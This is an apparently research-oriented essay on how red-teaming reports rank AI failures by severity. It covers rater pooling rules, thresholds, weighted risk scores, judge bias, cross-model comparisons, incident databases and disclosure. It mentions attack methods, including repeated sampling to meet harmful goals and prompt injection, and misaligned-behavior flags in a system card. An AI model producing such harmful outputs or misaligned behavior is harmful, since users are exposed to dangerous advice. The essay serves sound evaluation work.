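Some cases may not be failures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that another research team had used as examples of requests that break AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. In a forced-distribution sort, a harmless answer would take a place at the mild end and push a real failure towards the severe end.

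### Combining the raters' orders

Adding up the ranks is the simplest way to combine several raters' rankings. Organisers can also compare the cases in pairs and rank one above another if most raters considered it worse. A more cautious rule ranks each case by the highest place any rater gave it. For the three raters above, rank sums and majorities both produce the order A, B, C, D, E, F. The highest-place rule differs only in tying A with B and D with E.

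The choice of rule matters more when one rater notices something the others miss. Suppose F is advice to give a child ten times the correct dose of a painkiller, and rater 3 is a nurse who realises the dose could kill. She moves F from fifth place to first and leaves her other cases in the same order.

| Rule | Pooled order | Place of F |
|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | A, B, C, F, D, E | Fourth |
| Majority in each pair | A, B, C, D, F, E | Fifth |
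| Highest placement | A, B and F tied, then C and D tied, then E | Tied for first |

A report on the three worst failures would omit the overdose under either of the first two rules, but would include it in place of C under the third.

The highest-placement rule lets one careless rater put any case at the top, and this risk grows with the size of the panel. If ten people ordered six cases at random, each case would have an 84% chance of coming first on at least one list.

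Majority votes between pairs of outputs sometimes produce no overall order. In the opening example, the nurse's order was overdose, address, slur, and the caseworker's was address, slur, overdose. If a third person's order is slur, overdose, address, then two of the three consider the overdose worse than the address, two consider the address worse than the slur, and two consider the slur worse than the overdose. The rank sums are also equal, so any order the organisers published would come from their tie-breaking rule.

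A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single judge. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) used three language models to judge whether attacks on other models had succeeded, with a fourth model's verdicts as the reference. The best judge matched the reference 89.3% of the time, and the majority vote 88.1%. In the Leak Replay attack category, the best judge scored 79% but the majority scored only 64%, because the two weaker judges often outvoted the best one. These were yes-or-no verdicts on success, but a panel ranking severity could outvote its only medical expert in the same way.

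### Deciding how many cases to feature

In the example before the nurse's change, the rank sums are 4, 7, 9, 13, 14 and 16. The largest gap is between third and fourth place, so featuring three cases seems natural. The cutoff is less clear when we count how many raters put each case in their own top three.

| Case | Pooled place | Raters who put it in their top three |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
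| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 1 |
| F | 6 | 0 |

Organisers can check how much a short list depends on the raters by resampling them. They draw three raters at random from the original three, allowing repeats, and pool the rankings again. Of the 27 equally likely draws, 22 give A, B and C as the top three, four give A, B and D, and one gives A, C and E. The pooled list is a fairly stable summary of these raters, though three people are too few to show what other raters would think. Featuring four cases would be harder to defend, because D would take fourth place with a rank sum only one lower than E's, even though rater 3 ranked D the mildest.

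When raters or model judges use a scale, organisers often set a threshold instead of a number of cases. *Responsible AI Model Evaluations* (Naik, 2026) reports 468 "critical findings" from 26,500 automated evaluations of seven models, defining "critical" as a severity of at least 8 out of 10. A judge who scored every output one point lower would report fewer critical findings from the same outputs.

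The choice of threshold has less effect if a judge rarely uses the middle of the scale. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o score responses from 0 to 10, the attack success rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% as they moved the threshold, because most scores were close to 0 or 10. Such scores would be of little use for ranking failures, since most would tie near the top.

Thresholds can also determine which failures people look at. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, used fixed rules to assign faults in an AI system for auditing documents to four levels of severity. The 243 faults at the second-highest level went to people for investigation, and the 10,210 at the level below went to automated tracking with periodic sampling. This cut the number of faults people had to investigate by a factor of 43. But if the rules had rated 1% of the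 tracked faults too low, about 102 faults that deserved investigation would have gone to tracking instead, where sampling might have missed them.

### Severity in a combined score

Some reports rank failures by a score that combines severity with other qualities. In *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming method, a model judge rates each failure from 1 to 5 on severity, blast radius (how far its effects spread) and reproducibility. The judge also gives its confidence from 0 to 1, which the method multiplies by 5. The risk score is a weighted average of these four values, and thresholds convert that score into a priority from P0 (most urgent) to P3.

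Users choose the weights and thresholds. The paper suggests that a consumer product might emphasise severity and a business system might emphasise blast radius. In the invented example below, the emphasised quality has a weight of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each.

| | Overdose | Slur |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 2 |
| Blast radius | 1 | 4 |
| Reproducibility | 1 | 5 |
| Confidence × 5 | 4 | 5 |
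| Risk score, emphasis on severity | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Risk score, emphasis on blast radius | 1.7 | 4.0 |

If the thresholds are 4, 3 and 2, weights that emphasise severity make the overdose P0 and the slur P2, while weights that emphasise blast radius make the slur P0 and the overdose P3. Either set of weights could suit some product, but a reader who sees only the priorities can't tell that the judge rated the overdose as far more severe.

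Counting the judge's confidence toward a failure's score moves a severe failure down the list when the judge is unsure about it, although it may be the one that most needs a person's opinion. If all four weights are equal, a failure loses 0.75 points when the judge's confidence falls from 1 to 0.4.

The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) sets severity automatically, using the category of the attacker's goal and a score for how completely the system complied. Two failures with the same category and score would get the same label, even if one answer gave twice the correct dose and the other gave ten times the correct dose. The method also mixes severity with the attack's success, although a partial answer to a dangerous request may do more damage than a full answer to a milder one.

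Scoring severity separately from other qualities lets readers rank failures by severity alone. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), experts used a detailed rubric to give each failure four scores from 1 to 10, for severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility.

### Comparing one report with another

Developers often want to know whether a new model's failures are milder than its predecessor's. Separate forced-distribution sorts of each model's failures can't answer this, because 16 fatal errors by the old model and 16 clumsy phrasings by the new one would fill the columns in the same way. Separate ordinary rankings have the same limitation, because they only compare each failure with others in the same list.

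The simplest remedy is to mix both models' failures in one set and hide which model produced each. Suppose raters sort eight failures from each model into the seven columns of the earlier 16-case example. If they consider all the old model's failures worse than all the new model's, the old model's failures will average 1.25 and the new model's −1.25. This would show that the new failures were milder, but it would not show how much milder they were or how often each model fails.

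Two teams that work separately need some cases in common to compare their rankings. Suppose each team ranks ten failures, and both lists include case X. If X is the most severe in one list and the least severe in the other, then every other failure in the second list is more severe than every other failure in the first, provided both teams use the same standard. If X is in the middle of both lists, the teams can infer little about how the remaining cases compare. With several common cases, the teams could also test whether they share a standard by checking whether they put those cases in the same order.

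Running two models on the same tasks makes a comparison more credible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for "higher-severity misaligned behavior" as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. Unlike a forced distribution, a count above a fixed threshold can fall, either because failures became rarer or because they became milder. If the earlier model had 1,000 failures and 200 were above the threshold, a newer model could halve that count with 500 failures of the same mix of severity or with 1,000 milder ones. OpenAI's overview at the front of the card doesn't define "higher-severity" or explain who or what assigned that label.

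OpenAI warns in the same card that readers generally shouldn't compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, datasets and graders change. Comparing scores between companies is even harder. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares three results on prompt injection, which means hiding malicious instructions in text that a model reads. Anthropic reported that its defences stopped 96% of attacks, a separate company found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20%, and OpenAI reported a score of 0.86 on a related test for older models. The article acknowledges that the metrics and attack methods differ, but still concludes that the gap suggests Anthropic's model is better protected. The figures can't support that conclusion, because the difference in methods could account for the whole gap.

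### Attack success rates

The best evidence on how methods change a report's conclusions concerns attack success, not severity, but severity rankings are open to similar errors.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of success rates are not based on valid measurements. They say that for a comparison to be fair, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing and estimate them accurately.

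One of their examples violates the first condition. A team reported that its attack method met 89% of its harmful goals, compared with 31% for a rival method. The team generated 392 answers per goal for its own method and picked the most promising, while the rival had one answer per goal. If a single answer has only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the extra attempts could explain much of the difference. In their own test of another model, Chouldechova and colleagues met 83% of the goals just by sending each undisguised request 50 times.

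Repeated attempts would distort a severity comparison too. If testers took the worst of 392 answers from one model and a single answer from another, then ranked them together, the first model's answers would tend to rank as more severe even if the two models behaved identically.

Biased judges violate the second condition. In another example, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. Yet the judge reports success rates of 60% and 46%. This would happen if the judge caught 90% of the real successes on the first system and counted 30% of the failures as successes, but caught only 76% of the successes on the second and miscounted 16% of the failures. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system.

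Wan and colleagues found that the choice of evaluator could reverse a comparison between two real models.

| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 could rank as the safer model in a report based on the HarmBench classifier and as the more dangerous one in a report based on OpenAI Moderation. The classifier missed many of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation, while OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The human labels are a useful reference but not definitive, since they came from a single researcher.

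Overall agreement in that study was high because all eight evaluators rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses. They unanimously accepted only ten and disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses the researcher had labelled successes. The evaluators therefore disagreed most often about the outputs that a red-team report would feature.

Erez and colleagues tested Garak, a popular program that attacks a model automatically and reports how often each kind of attack succeeds. They scored the same set of about 23,000 responses twice, once with Garak's usual evaluators, which mostly match keywords, and once with a language model. The two methods disagreed about more than 5% of the responses in 22 of the 25 attack categories, which the study therefore counted as unstable. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories and exceeded 50% in six.

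The 5% threshold is strict, so "unstable" covers both small and very large disagreements. The researchers also report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They based these margins on how often the language model disagreed with a second, more thorough model. A success rate would move by the full margin only if all the disagreements went the same way, so 33 points is closer to a worst case than a typical error.

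### Testing a ranking against other severity orders

Organisers can also recalculate their results with a different severity order to see what changes. *AI Harmonics* did this for its index, which is higher when a category of harm falls mainly on groups that the user has ranked as severely affected. The paper ranked nine groups, with artists at the bottom and the government and general public at the top. Political and economic harm had the highest index (0.85), and financial and business harm the lowest (0.51).

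They then made one, two or five random swaps of neighbouring groups in the severity order. The ranking of harm categories hardly changed, with correlations between 0.97 and 1.00. This is encouraging, but the test is mild, because nine groups form 36 pairs and five such swaps can reverse at most five of them. By contrast, Raters 2 and 3 in the six-case example disagree about seven of 15 pairs. The correlations also seem to be based on averages of 20 random sets of swaps, which would smooth out the effect of any one set.

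Larger changes to the order of the groups can change the index a great deal. When the researchers chose the most extreme orders for each category, the index for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. This category came first largely because it mainly affects the groups at the top of the researchers' own order, and they describe that order as only an illustration. Under the formula, reversing the order turns an index of x into 1 − x. Political and economic harm would then drop to 0.15 and come last, while financial and business harm would come first with 0.49.

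The ranking is reliable if users broadly agree about which groups are most severely affected and differ only over the order of groups ranked next to each other. It does not correct for wider disagreement, which raters without shared criteria may have.

### How incident databases assign severity

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems already in use, and some rate severity with written definitions. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* classification has five levels, from "negligible" to "critical". "Moderate" includes an injury or a material effect on someone's finances or civil liberties, and "severe" includes the death of a small number of people. With these definitions, annotators don't have to decide for themselves how some unlike harms compare, such as an injury and a loss of civil liberties.

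Near misses count as much as actual harm. If a pharmacist stops a parent from giving a fatal dose, the incident is still rated "severe", and a reader could wrongly think the harm occurred.

Two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues then review the results. The database's description of this process includes no figure for how often the two chose the same level. The definitions seem not to have settled every case, because people died in eight of the 100 incidents but at most seven can have been rated "severe" or "critical". Annotators may have been unsure whether the AI system caused the remaining death. *AI Harmonics* also cites a 2025 paper by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, who reported that the database's curators often rate the same incident differently because information is incomplete.

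Language models can rate far more incidents than people can. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a version of Claude to rate each incident's severity in ten categories, such as physical harm and privacy. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a person's, and some were further off. Mylius doesn't claim that the same level means the same severity in different categories, so sorting all the ratings into one list would misuse them.

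A single published score can hide a large disagreement. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) describes a software vulnerability that the bug-reporting platform Huntr scored at 8.1 out of 10 ("high") and the US National Vulnerability Database scored at 3.5 ("low"). The paper notes that no benchmark records how much independent assessors disagree about the same report. Without that record, researchers can't tell how much of a model's apparent error is reasonable disagreement about the answer.

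### What a report should disclose

Academic red-teaming papers often leave out what readers need to assess a judgment about whether an output was harmful. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 18 left the definition of harm to the evaluating model, and only 13 used human annotators. The review excluded most company reports, so it doesn't show how often system cards or outside evaluators' reports have the same gaps.

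A report that ranks failures by severity needs to define severity and make the disclosures in this table. Each disclosure would expose a problem from the examples above.

| Disclosure | Problem it would expose |
|---|---|
| How testers chose cases and merged near-copies | Two extra copies of B put E ahead of D |
| Number of attempts behind each case | The worst of 392 answers competes with a single answer |
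| Who ranked the cases, with what expertise and guidance | Only the nurse recognises the fatal dose |
| Each rater's order, or each case's highest and lowest place | D comes fourth although one rater put it last |
| Pooling rule | The overdose comes fourth, fifth or joint first |
| Threshold, and the cases just below it | D misses the top three although one rater put it there |
| Severity scores before weighting | A slur becomes more urgent than an overdose |
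| Cases in common with earlier reports | Every model has a "most severe" failure, however mild |

A report that uses model judges also needs to disclose how their errors differ between kinds of case. Owiredu-Ashley found that a panel of model judges agreed closely with reference ratings of AI agents' actions (Krippendorff's α of 0.91) but failed to recognise escalation, in which a chain of actions leads to greater harm. Readers given only the α would not know that the panel might rank such chains too low.

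Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold a failure, such as an output with working instructions for a weapon. They can still publish the raters' rankings using case numbers. Sharing cases with other teams is harder, because outside evaluators would need private access to the withheld outputs.

The other disclosures need little space. For the six cases, assuming that the raters were security testers, a sufficient note could read:

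"Three security testers with no medical training separately ranked six failures, without criteria or discussion. The red team had already merged near-copies and made one attempt per case. It ordered the cases by the sum of their ranks and featured the top three. All three testers put A in their top three, two put B there, two put C there, one put D there, and one put E there. One tester ranked D last. Spearman correlations between pairs of testers ranged from 0.09 to 0.83. None of the cases appeared in last year's report, so readers can't tell from this list whether the new model's failures are milder."
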